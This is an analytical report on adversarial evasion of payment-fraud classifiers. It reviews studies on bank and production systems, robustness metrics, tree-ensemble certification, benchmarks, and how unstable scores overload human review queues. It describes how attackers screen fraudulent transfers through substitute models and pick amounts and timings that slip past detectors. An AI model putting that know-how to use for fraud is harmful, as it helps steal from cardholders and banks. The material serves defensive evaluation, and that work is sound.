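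Detecting fraud was also easier in these tests than in practice. The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, and the reported precision and recall imply that the classifiers flagged about 4% of genuine payments. Few payment firms could review or decline that many. A stricter limit on false alarms would require a higher threshold, which would probably make evasion easier.

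Some fraud detectors classify an account partly by its connections to others, using a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links of a network. Attackers who work together can change these links as well as the fields. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates gangs that add new nodes, with attributes and links, so that the detector classifies the gang's existing fraud nodes as harmless. The method outperformed earlier attacks of this type on five real networks. The tests covered spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, so they are weak evidence about card payments, where adding a convincing account may be much harder than posting a review.

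### A test on a bank's transactions

Carminati and colleagues used real bank records, which most researchers lack. Their two datasets, from the same banking group, contained about a million online banking transactions from 2012 to 2015. The bank had removed the frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones, designed with the bank's experts to resemble common schemes.

The attacker in these tests controls a customer's account and has seen a month of the customer's transactions, for example through malicious software on the customer's device. The receiving account is fixed, so the attacker fully controls only the amount and timing. Before making a transfer, the attacker runs it through a substitute model and drops it if that model classifies it as fraud. The bank's detector then ranks all transactions by risk and flags the top 1%, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

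The table shows the results for the least informed attacker, who trained the substitute on the older dataset and did not know how the bank built its fields. The attacker planned to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers, or €4 million in total. The last column shows the percentage of that total the attacker stole.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasion rate | Customers for whom the bank detected the attack | Share of target taken |
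|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 93% | 16% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 44% | 40% |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4% | 80% | 69% | 32% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| Forest combined with anomaly detection | 10.3% | 54% | 100% | 8% |
| The bank's own system | 88.5% | 95% | 6% | 54% |

The evasion rate overstates the attacker's success. It counts only the transfers that the substitute model had passed, about 58% of those planned, and it averages over customers, so a customer with two successful transfers counts as much as one with twenty. Against the random forest, the attacker got 16% of the target amount of money, and the bank noticed something wrong for 93% of the customers. Carminati and colleagues concluded that this risk of detection would make the attack unattractive to a real criminal.

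Part of the evasion rate also reflects frauds that the detectors would have missed without the attack. The bank's own system missed 88.5% of ordinary artificial frauds, so its 95% evasion rate is only slightly worse than normal. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings for that system but tuned the other detectors. The attack made a real difference against the random forest, which normally missed less than 4% of frauds.

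The attacker did better with fewer, larger transfers. With five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers, the evasion rate against the random forest hardly changed, at 62%, but the bank detected the attack for only 68% of the customers and the attacker took 34% of the target. The study's summary gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the lowest rate in the detailed results is 45%, against the detector that combines a forest with anomaly detection.

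Partial knowledge of the bank's system helped the attacker only a little. Against the neural network, the evasion rate was 85% to 89% for the least informed attacker and 85% to 93% for one who knew how the bank built its fields. Full knowledge raised the rate to 100% against every detector, but the test design guarantees this result because the attacker's substitute model is then identical to the bank's detector, and the attacker drops every transfer that the bank would have flagged.

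The share of planned transfers left after a fully informed attacker screens them against the bank's model is the more informative figure. In the plan with 20 transfers per customer, 39% were left when the model was a random forest and 99.5% when it was logistic regression. Even an attacker who made no mistakes would have to abandon most of the plan if the bank used the random forest. This limit applies only to the amounts and timings that the researchers let the attacker consider.

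### A test on a production system

Cartella and colleagues attacked a system in daily use. They altered fraudulent transactions with the help of a substitute model and submitted 44 of them. The system gave 35 (80%) a lower score than the original transaction, and it accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without human review.

This is the most realistic of the tests but the hardest for outsiders to check, because the researchers disclosed only these results, for reasons of confidentiality and security. They do not say what kind of transactions the system handles, which fields they changed, how they chose the 44 frauds, or how many of the other 38 the system sent to a reviewer and how many it declined. The danger would be quite different if all 38 had gone to experienced reviewers than if most had been declined outright.

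The sample is also small. Even if the 44 frauds were a fair sample of those the system faces, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 27%. Cartella and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the training data, an advantage a criminal would usually lack.

In the loan tests, the researchers computed each change on the model they were attacking, which helps explain their perfect success rate. For the production system, they had to compute the changes on a substitute model and rely on them working on the real one too. Of the 44 altered frauds, 35 received a lower score, but far fewer scored low enough for automatic approval.

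The bank's transactions date from 2012 to 2015 and the production test was published in 2021, so neither test shows how often evasion would succeed against the systems that banks and shops use today.

### What fraudsters do outside the laboratory

A fraudster whose $240 order is declined may try $90 on the next card, use a different email address, or move to another shop. This ordinary adaptation can lower the fraud score without any knowledge of machine learning. In a computed adversarial example, a program chooses the change, using a substitute model or the classifier's past responses.

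Researchers carried out all of the attacks in the tests above, so the results are evidence of what criminals could achieve, not of what they do. Cartella and colleagues present computed attacks as a method fraudsters might adopt. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most fraudsters do not seem to consider the cardholder's past behaviour when they first use a stolen card. Fraudsters who ignore that behaviour are unlikely to be calculating how to imitate it.

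A computed attack would be hard to prove from payment records alone. An order for $234 looks the same whether a program calculated the amount or the fraudster guessed it. A long series of small, systematic variations across many cards might raise suspicion, but a patient person could produce the same pattern by trial and error.

The distinction may matter less to a business than to researchers, because a fraud that gets through costs the same either way. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a method developed at Amazon that combines several risk scores in an adversarial environment and decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators, given a limit on the number of investigations or on losses. Amazon evidently plans for fraudsters who respond to its defences, whether or not they use a computer to do so.

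## How is the robustness of a fraud classifier measured?

The same test can produce very different success rates depending on the measure. The least informed attacker in Carminati and colleagues' study had an evasion rate of 63% against the random forest but got only 16% of the money. Testers therefore have to agree on a measure before they can compare classifiers. Some measure how much a single fraud must change to get through, while others measure how much fraud the whole system still catches when fraudsters make such changes.

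### The smallest change that evades the classifier

Take a fraudulent transaction x that the classifier catches, so that its score s(x) is above the threshold τ. The smallest perturbation p that gets it through has the size

r*(x) = min ‖p‖ such that s(x + p) ≤ τ

where ‖p‖ is whatever distance the tester has chosen. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use the largest change in any single field. If the tester can put a price on each change, cost replaces distance:

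c*(x) = min C(x → x′) such that s(x′) ≤ τ

where C(x → x′) is the cost of turning x into x′.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, computed this minimum exactly for phishing websites. Their data describe each site by 30 fields, each of which can be suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Each change is scored by the effort it requires. A change that the operator can make within a day counts as one unit, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, counts as four. The program tested altered versions of a site in order of increasing total effort and stopped at the first one the classifier accepted, so no permitted combination of changes with a lower total would have been accepted.

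The flip rate within a budget B summarises these costs over many frauds:

F(B) = share of caught frauds with c*(x) ≤ B

The survival rate, S(B) = 1 − F(B), is the share of originally caught frauds that the classifier still catches when an attacker can spend up to B on changing each one. F(B) is the flip rate. Suppose the classifier originally catches five frauds. The cheapest changes that let four of them evade detection cost 10 cents, 30 cents, $20 and $20.30, and no change lets the fifth evade detection. The flip rate is then 40% with a budget of $1 and 80% with a budget of $25.

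A curve of S(B) is more informative than a median cost. In one variant of the phishing test, Allagan and colleagues did not let attackers make the slowest changes, such as making a new domain look long established. When tree ensembles relied mainly on the fields those changes would alter, 17% to 19% of the sites could no longer evade detection. The median cost stayed at 2 because the researchers calculated it only over the sites that still could.

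With all 30 fields, the median evasion cost was 2 for each of the four kinds of classifier they tested. They explain the agreement by a cost floor: if at least half of the caught sites can evade through a single change at the lowest cost, the median cannot exceed that cost. However, whether half of the sites can do so depends on the classifier, and here only 31% could evade at a cost of 1. The result covers four models on one dataset, and a model that relied on other fields could still do better.

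An attack's success rate also depends on which records are counted. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 frauds and an attack gets 20 of those 80 through. The flip rate among caught frauds is 25%, but the classifier now misses 40 of the 100, including the 20 it missed before the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of altered records that the model gets wrong, which is 100% minus the accuracy under attack. They note that this rate measures the attack's own effect only if the model classified every record correctly before the attack.

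If the test starts from all 100 frauds, for example, the attack success rate is 40%, although the attack caused only 20 of the 40 errors.

### Recall and PR-AUC under attack

Recall under attack is the share of frauds that the classifier still flags after fraudsters have altered them. The tester has to limit false alarms, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Testers commonly set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of legitimate records. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of malicious software packages, the best detector caught 95% of the malicious packages at this setting, but only 24% after the researchers disguised the code.

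Fraud teams have reason to fix the number of alerts instead, because it determines how many reviewers they need. If the team can handle k alerts, then

recall at k = frauds among the k highest scores ÷ all frauds

Measured recall can change considerably depending on whether the test fixes the threshold or the number of payments reviewed. The classifier in the first section's example flagged 5,510 of a million payments and caught 510 of 680 frauds. Suppose an attack moves the scores of 200 of those 510 frauds just below the threshold. At the same threshold, recall falls from 75% to 46%. If the team still reviews 5,510 payments, however, it also reviews the 200 with the next-highest scores. If 150 of the altered frauds are among them, recall is 68%. An attacker who expects the team to do this will aim for scores further below the threshold.

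A threshold that produces the right number of alerts today may not do so later. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the intrusion study, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on earlier traffic, but the rate on later traffic was 1.4% to 1.6%. On a million remote payments, that increase would mean about 4,000 to 6,000 extra false alarms.

Precision under attack can be misleading if fraud is more common in the test data than in real payments. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) altered malicious network traffic and left legitimate traffic alone. Recall for XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, fell from 99.9% to 45.1%, while its false positive rate stayed at 0.57%. Its precision never dropped below 98.7%, but half of the test records were attacks. If 680 of every million payments were fraudulent, the same recall and false positive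 rates would give a precision of about 11% before the attack and 5% after it.

To measure PR-AUC under attack, the tester replaces records with their altered versions and recalculates the PR-AUC. The result depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack lowers every fraud's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and all legitimate payments score below 0.2, the PR-AUC remains a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer catches any fraud. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite on European card payments, where an attack lowered a neural network's PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 without changing any decisions.

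The lowest possible PR-AUC is above zero. If π is the share of frauds and every fraud ranks below every legitimate payment, the area is approximately

1 − ((1 − π) / π) × ln(1 / (1 − π))

The minimum possible PR-AUC depends on π, the share of frauds in the test data. When fraud is rare, the minimum is about π/2, or half the score of a random ranking. If 20% of records are fraudulent, it is about 0.11. A PR-AUC under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing π.

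### Attacks and certificates

When an attack flips a decision, the size of the change it made is an upper bound on r*, the size of the smallest change that would flip that decision. There may be a smaller change that the attack did not find. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size flips the decision, so that size is a lower bound on r*.

Chen and colleagues calculated both bounds for gradient-boosting models and compared them with the exact value. They scaled every field to run from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the test records.

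| Data | Certified lower bound | Exact smallest change | Smallest change the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnoses | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Diabetes diagnoses | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| Particle collisions | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |
| Spam web pages | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

Either bound would have been good enough on the breast cancer data. On the spam pages, the attack's bound was about 35 times the model's true robustness, and the certificate's bound was about a third below it.

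Attacks and certificates also bound rates such as recall. If an attack leaves a classifier with 70% recall and certificates cover 55% of all frauds, its recall against the best possible attack within the same budget is between 55% and 70%. Narrowing a wide gap requires a stronger attack or a tighter certificate.

Even an exact result applies only to altered versions of the frauds in the test. The XGBoost model in the intrusion study withstood nearly all perturbations, but it detected on average only 40.2% of attacks from a family left out of its training data. A high robustness score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will catch a new kind of fraud.

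### How to certify a tree ensemble

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box, which is a range of values for every field. A record reaches the leaf only if all its values are within those ranges. For a single tree, a program can find r* by measuring the distance from the record to every box that gives the opposite decision and taking the shortest.

An ensemble is harder to certify because its output depends on one leaf from each tree, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees. Many combinations are impossible, since a record can reach two leaves only if their boxes overlap. Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a region. A program can therefore find the possible combinations by comparing boxes in pairs.

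The invented headphones model from the second section illustrates the procedure. It flags the $240 order because its trees' outputs add up to −0.90, which is above the threshold of −1.44. Suppose we add a fourth tree that adds 0.90 to the sum for amounts below $236 and nothing otherwise. The attacker can change the amount by up to $10 but can't change other fields.

The quickest method takes the lowest output that each tree can give between $230 and $250. These are −0.70, −0.50, −0.55 and 0, which add up to −1.75. This is below the threshold, so the method can't certify the order. But no amount produces that total, because the first three outputs require an amount below $235 and the last requires at least $236. Combining trees before adding the minimums removes such impossible totals:

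| Trees the program combines | Lower bound on the sum | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.75 | no |
| 1 and 4 | −1.45 | no |
| 1, 2 and 4 | −1.15 | yes |
| All four | −0.90 | yes |

The program can stop after combining three trees because it has already proved that no permitted amount gets the order approved, even though it has not yet computed the true minimum of −0.90. Chen and colleagues' program finds the largest change it can certify by repeating the calculation for different sizes of change, halving the remaining range each time.

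On the particle data, stopping early with a certificate cut the average time per record from 68 minutes to 1.29 seconds. Verification can still be slow for large models. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially with model size and ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset.

The method allows a different range for each field, so a fraud team can fix the bank's own data and vary only the mutable fields. Ranges can't express a rule such as "the total equals the count times the average", so they can include records that could never occur. These records don't invalidate a certificate, but the program may fail to certify a payment because of one of them.

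Each certificate also covers only one transaction and the records near it. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, instead divide the whole input space into regions where the model's output is constant. They then estimate how many regions have a counterpart that differs only in chosen fields but gets a substantially different output. This could reveal weaknesses that a sample of known frauds misses. However, a region counts equally whether it contains thousands of real payments or none.

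### Moves between approval, review and decline

The measures so far are for a system with one threshold, but a system with a review band has two. The table uses invented counts to show what might happen to 1,000 fraudulent orders when fraudsters alter them.

| Before the attack | Approved after | Reviewed after | Declined after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 195 | 5 | 0 | 200 |
| Reviewed | 90 | 200 | 10 | 300 |
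| Declined | 20 | 175 | 305 | 500 |
| Total | 305 | 380 | 315 | 1,000 |

The attack changes the treatment of 300 orders, a flip rate of 30%. A tester could also correctly report the rate as 11.5%, counting only moves into or out of automatic approval, or as 20.5%, counting only moves into or out of automatic decline.

The 30% rate also doesn't show the direction of the moves. In 15 cases, the fraudster's changes made the system treat the order more strictly. The most common move, from decline to review, is harmful only if the reviewer then approves the order.

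Suppose reviewers stop 70% of the frauds they see. Before the attack, 290 frauds succeed, of which the system approves 200 and reviewers miss 90. After the attack, 419 succeed. If all 300 moves had been from decline to review, 380 frauds would have succeeded. If all had been from review to approval, 500 would have succeeded. The flip rate would have been 30% in both cases.

Legitimate orders need a separate table. Moving a legitimate order from approval to review takes staff time and may annoy the customer, while moving a fraudulent order to review benefits the business. A combined count would have no clear meaning.

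### FraudBench and the effect of test rules

FraudBench, a set of tests by Zeng and colleagues, examines how much the result depends on the rules of the test. It uses four datasets: the European card payments, the IEEE-CIS online transactions, simulated card payments generated by the program Sparkov, and loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. The Lending Club data concern loan default, not fraud. The researchers tested a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression, with and without defences.

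They applied up to four sets of rules, which they call protocols:

- **Unconstrained attack:** the attacker can change every field by up to 0.1 in standardised units, even if the resulting record is impossible.
- **Filtering afterwards:** the attack is the same, but a checker then rejects impossible records.
- **Constraints inside the attack:** the program repairs the record after each of the attack's ten steps.
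- **Constraints plus a mask:** the program also freezes every field that the attacker could not influence.

One of the repairs concerns loan instalments. For a loan amount L, a monthly interest rate r and a term of t months, the instalment must be

L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack raises the loan to $10,500, the program changes the instalment to $348.75. Under filtering, a record with any other instalment would fail the check.

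The main attack was CAPGD, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy designed for tabular data. It follows the gradient of the model's error, so Zeng and colleagues could use it properly only on the neural network. The table shows the average number of feasible flips over three runs.

| Data | Filtering afterwards | Constraints inside the attack | Constraints plus mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
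| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An auditor who only filtered the Lending Club results would have concluded that the attack almost never works. Filtering measures how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to produce valid records, but an attacker who knows the rules will look for valid records from the start. The European card data have anonymous fields and no such rules, so the researchers ran no constrained attack on them.

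### Why the mask has opposite effects

On the Lending Club data, the attack produced more feasible flips with the mask, even though the attacker could change fewer fields, because the mask eliminated infeasible flips while hardly changing the total. With constraints alone, 73.2% of the flips were feasible, which implies a total of about 2,829. With the mask, the attack flipped 2,832 decisions, all of them feasible.

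The constrained attack on these loans mainly corrected the instalment and could still break other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. Those counts come from credit records, which a borrower can't edit, so a mask that freezes them also prevents the attack from breaking this rule. Changing the fields left to the borrower was evidently enough to flip the decisions.

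On IEEE-CIS, 47.4% of the flips were feasible with constraints alone, which implies about 198 flips in total. The mask reduced that total to 4.3. The neural network's PR-AUC was 0.433 without an attack, 0.079 under the constrained attack and 0.412 with the mask. On this dataset, the attack had relied on fields that the mask stopped it from changing.

The IEEE-CIS model may still be vulnerable, because the budget of 0.1 also rules out some easy changes. The data represent a card type as a set of columns, with 1 for the actual type and 0 for the others. The attack can lower the 1 to 0.9 and raise a 0 to 0.1, but the repair then picks the largest value and restores the original type. The attack therefore can't change the category in any field repaired this way. Kireev and colleagues' attacker, who could switch categories on the same data, often succeeded by changing just the email domain and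 device.

### What FraudBench counts as a flip

Zeng and colleagues count a flip whenever a decision changes after the attack, whether or not the record is fraudulent or the original decision was correct. The counts therefore include legitimate records that the classifier flagged only after the attack, and the published totals do not separate these from evasions. For example, the 2,832.3 flips on Lending Club cannot be read as the number of bad loans that the attack got approved.

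The PR-AUC on these loans, 0.105 under the attack, also suggests that the attack changed both groups. This is essentially the worst possible value when 20% of borrowers default, so almost every defaulter must have scored lower than almost every borrower who repaid. Lowering only the defaulters' scores would be unlikely to produce this ranking, because the safest borrowers already have very low scores.

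A criminal gains nothing directly from getting other people's legitimate payments flagged, so a useful measure of evasion would count only the frauds that the classifier catches at first but approves after the criminal alters them.

### Why the ranking of models reversed

To compare all three models, the researchers used Square Attack, which does not need gradients. On IEEE-CIS, the order depended entirely on whether they filtered the results:

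| Model | PR-AUC under unconstrained attack | PR-AUC after filtering | Flips before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 192.0 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 213.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 109.3 |

The neural network went from best to worst after filtering. XGBoost had the lowest PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, about the same as a random ranking, but also the fewest flips. A team would therefore have chosen a different model by flip count than by PR-AUC.

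The figures after filtering probably reflect ordinary performance more than robustness. The neural network's PR-AUC after filtering is 0.432, almost identical to its 0.433 without an attack. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the CAPGD attack produced no feasible records, so filtering should have left nothing to rank. Yet the published PR-AUCs after filtering exactly match those without an attack. The software may have restored the original record whenever the altered one was invalid, although it is described as removing such records.

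The reversal shows that the rules of a test can determine which model appears best. FraudBench never ran Square Attack with constraints enforced during the attack, so its results don't establish which model would be best against an attacker who obeys them. Its most realistic protocols therefore provide no evidence about XGBoost on its own, the model in the benchmark closest to what many fraud teams use.

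### Two attacks on the same model

On the European card payments, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, which suggests a strong classifier. Under HopSkipJump, its PR-AUC was 0.002, about what a random ranking would score.

The gap between the HopSkipJump and Square Attack results could reflect a better attack, a larger budget or both, because Zeng and colleagues state a budget of 0.1 for Square Attack but none for HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's decision, not its score. It starts from a record that already gets the wrong decision and moves it closer to the original. Unless the tester rejects results beyond a fixed distance, the final change can be much larger than Square Attack's budget allows. If both attacks had the same budget, HopSkipJump's result would be the better guide to robustness, because it would show that Square Attack had missed effective changes.

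The results on the other datasets are inconclusive. XGBoost scored 0.037 under Square Attack and 0.060 under HopSkipJump on IEEE-CIS, and 0.179 and 0.185 on Lending Club. Square Attack had already reduced the ranking to about the level of chance or below, so a larger budget could not have made it much worse.

The card results also rest on only about ten frauds. The researchers used a 10% sample of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that sample, which leaves about 5,700 card payments. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the Square Attack result was 0.223. The researchers ran HopSkipJump three times on the card data, twice on IEEE-CIS and once on Lending Club.

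Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few for such rare fraud. They also express their budget in standardised units rather than money. A tester without cost data can at least convert such a budget into ordinary units. The intrusion study did this and found that a budget of 0.2 allowed a typical field to change by a factor of 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by a factor of 5.

### Comparison with TabularBench

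*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), an earlier and broader benchmark by the researchers who designed CAPGD, evaluated more than 200 neural models on five datasets covering loans, phishing addresses, malware, network traffic from hijacked computers, and survival in intensive care. It included no tree ensembles or payment data.

Their way of counting is better suited to studying evasion. They attacked only records from the class that matters, such as phishing addresses or bad loans, and only those that the model had classified correctly. If an attack produced an invalid record, they restored the original and counted the attempt as a failure. Their attack combines CAPGD with an evolutionary search. Both parts try to satisfy the rules while searching for a change that flips the model's classification, so invalid results are less likely than in FraudBench's filtering test.

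On the Lending Club loans, five types of neural network with ordinary training had similar accuracy without an attack, between 66.4% and 69.5%. Under attack, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 53.6%. Simonetto and colleagues also found that, with ordinary training, a model's robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints did not predict its robustness to attacks that obeyed them. This supports FraudBench's case for building the constraints into the attack.

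The two benchmarks' results on these loans are not directly comparable because the benchmarks limit changes differently. TabularBench limits the Euclidean distance to 0.5, while FraudBench lets each of 188 processed columns change by 0.1. On a common scale, FraudBench's limit would allow a Euclidean distance of up to 1.4. Neither benchmark has a review band, so their results don't separate frauds that reach a reviewer from frauds that the system approves automatically.

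### What a robustness report should state

A reader who wants to compare two classifiers, or repeat a test, needs the following:

- the thresholds in use, which of them the attacker tried to cross, and the number of alerts they produce
- how the tester chose the frauds, how many there were, and whether the success rate includes frauds the classifier had already missed
- the fields the attacker could change, the rules for a feasible record, and whether the attack obeyed them throughout or the tester filtered the results
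- the budget in money or effort, or at least in the original units of each field
- what the attacker knew about the model and how many attempts each attack had
- the result of every attack at the same budget, and a certified lower bound if one is available
- recall at a fixed number of alerts before and after the attack, and PR-AUC together with the share of frauds in the test data
- a three-way table of moves between approval, review and decline, with separate counts for fraudulent and legitimate transactions
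- the dates of the training and test data, the number of runs, and how much the results varied between them

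## What happens to human review when scores are unstable?

An order may enter or leave the review queue when its score crosses a threshold, so unstable scores change how many orders reviewers get and which ones. Reviewers' decisions also supply some of the labels used to train the next model, so the effects can last longer than the attack or fault that made the scores unstable.

### Three moves across the merchant's thresholds

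The table shows three $240 orders at the merchant studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues, where orders scoring from 500 to 617 go to human review. As before, a missed fraud costs $720 and a wrong decline costs $192. The table assumes that reviewers stop half of the frauds they see, roughly the share they stopped in tests without explanations, and wrongly decline one in ten of the legitimate orders.

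| Order | Score | Treatment | Average cost before | Average cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 640 → 560 | decline → review | $0 | $360 |
| Fraudulent | 520 → 490 | review → approval | $360 | $720 |
| Legitimate | 480 → 510 | approval → review | $0 | $19, plus the reviewer's time |

Reviewers never see a fraud that evades the classifier, so the business may learn of it only when the cardholder complains.

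If reviewers stop a share r of the frauds they see, the first move costs 3(1 − r) times the order's value and the second costs 3r times its value. The second therefore costs more when reviewers catch more than half of these frauds. A business with good reviewers loses more when a fraud's score falls below the lower threshold, which a drop of 30 points was enough to cause in this example.

Evasion at the lower threshold can also reduce the fraud rate in the review queue. Suppose that 1,000 orders are waiting for review and 150 are fraudulent, which matches the merchant's actual rate of 15%. If the scores of 50 fraudulent orders fall below 500, the queue shrinks to 950 orders and its fraud rate falls to 10.5%. A manager who saw only those two figures might conclude that fraud was declining.

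The third move can happen without a fraudster. A genuine order can end up in the queue because the customer bought a new phone or sent a gift to a new address, or because the merchant retrained its model. Such moves can add a lot of work because most orders are legitimate. The merchant reviews about 15% to 21% of its orders, depending on how the cases sent by its special rules overlap with the other shares. The queue would grow by a fifth if only about 4% or 5% of the automatically approved orders crossed 500. An attack that moved every automatically declined order into review would increase the queue by about as much, 15% to 22%.

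An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. Lunghi and colleagues mention a general type of attack in which false positives make a system unavailable to its users. A flood of harmless but suspicious-looking orders could similarly keep reviewers from getting to the frauds, though this is an inference from the general attack.

### Why a queue slows down before it is full

Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulate fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, including the people who review suspicious transfers. They assume a median review time of 6 minutes. Some cases take much longer, so the mean is higher. For the lognormal distribution they use, with a spread of σ = 0.6, it is

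6 × e^(0.6² / 2) ≈ 7.2 minutes

One reviewer can therefore handle about 8.4 alerts an hour, and six can handle about 50. The simulated team has six reviewers and receives enough alerts to occupy five, or about 42 an hour. A 20% increase in alerts would use all of the team's capacity.

Waiting times rise well before that point. Alerts arrive irregularly and some reviews are long, so a team with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear each backlog. The figures in the table come from a standard queueing theory approximation for the six reviewers, which assumes that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate and that each one waits until someone reviews it.

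| Alerts per hour | Increase | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | none | 3 minutes |
| 46 | 10% | 8 minutes |
| 48.5 | 16% | 23 minutes |
| 50 | 20% | grows without limit |

These waits are calculated from the simulator's assumptions, not measured in the simulation. Real alerts also bunch at busy hours, so a team with enough capacity for the whole day can still fall behind in the afternoon.

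### What waiting does to an instant payment

A Pix transfer normally settles within seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse it afterwards. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, the rules let a bank hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In their simulator, the money goes through if no reviewer has decided by then, so an overloaded team approves some flagged transfers by default.

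A victim can still ask for the money back, but the receiving bank can return only what remains in the account. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery mechanism returned about 9% of the value in accepted claims. In a case from the central bank's training material, fraudsters moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The money left the first accounts within two to four minutes, while a notice from one bank to another takes one to three minutes.

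Card payments allow more time in some respects. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a two-stage system. A fast check has about a tenth of a second to stop a payment, and a slower model raises alerts after the payment is complete. Investigators then block the card if they confirm fraud. A delay at the second stage doesn't affect that payment, but it lets the fraudster keep using the card.

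### What PixSim finds when capacity changes

Zeimarani and colleagues compared two main ways of using the scores. The fixed rule uses two constant thresholds, as the merchant does. The queue-aware rule raises the review threshold as the queue grows. The table shows averages over ten simulated runs with the same underlying payments. "Lost" is the share of the victims' money that the banks neither stopped nor recovered. With no intervention, that share was 78%.

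| Reviewers | Fixed rule: alerts that expired | Fixed rule: lost | Queue-aware rule: alerts that expired | Queue-aware rule: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

Five reviewers with the original number of alerts are about as busy as six with 20% more alerts, so the second row roughly shows the effect of such an increase. Nearly a fifth of the alerts expired before anyone had decided on them.

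Four reviewers should have had time for about four-fifths of the work, but 59% of alerts expired, probably because the team takes cases in order of arrival. Once reviewers fall behind, they reach most cases too late to finish before the hold ends, so they waste effort on payments that settle anyway.

The fixed rule's advantage disappeared as the team shrank. With four reviewers, the queue-aware rule appeared to be better, so the researchers decided what result would confirm this and then tested it on ten new runs. The average difference was 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 5.1, so they did not confirm a reversal. Their results support the idea that the fixed rule's advantage depends on team size, but do not identify the best size or exactly where the two rules perform equally.

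Scheduling mattered as much as headcount. When the researchers spread the same working hours evenly over the day instead of matching them to the flow of payments, the share of alerts that expired under the fixed rule rose from 2% to 52%.

A surge in fraud can also overwhelm the rules. At twice the normal amount of fraud, the fixed rule's losses hardly changed. At five times, with the same team and thresholds, the rules stopped only 9% to 16% of the victims' money before it left, and losses ranged from 37% to 59%.

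### When the queue keeps moving but has the wrong cases

PixSim also tests unstable scores directly, by adding random noise to the log-odds of each score while keeping the six reviewers. The table gives the fixed rule's results, averaged over three runs.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Alerts that were transfers from victims | Victims' money in transfers the rule flagged or blocked | Alerts that expired | Lost |
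|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 88% | 2% | 12% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 13% | 1% | 57% |

The reviewers kept up with the alerts, but far fewer of those alerts were about victims' payments. A bank that monitored only waiting times and expired alerts would have noticed nothing wrong. (The first column understates the useful alerts, because some of the others concerned stolen money that criminals were moving onward.)

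The queue-aware rule failed at a lower noise level. When the noise had a standard deviation of 8, so many scores were close to 1 that the rule's highest permitted threshold, 0.999, could no longer control the queue, and 99% of alerts expired. At a standard deviation of 24, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate transfers over 20 days, compared with about 400 without noise.

These disturbances are extreme. A shift of 12 in log-odds turns a score of 0.001 into 0.994, while the loan application in the second section needed a drop of only 0.47 to cross its threshold. The noise was also random, whereas an attacker would push selected frauds in one direction. The test shows how review can fail when scores become unreliable, but not how large an attack would have to be to cause that failure.

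### How the assumptions compare with real review work

Review times and reviewers' accuracy in PixSim are assumptions. The simulated reviewers stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorised the payment, and they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate transfers. Their accuracy stays the same however long the queue gets. *FAA Framework* (2025), which proposes automating card fraud investigations with a language model, lists alert fatigue among investigators' main problems. If fatigue makes reviewers less accurate, PixSim understates the harm from a long queue.

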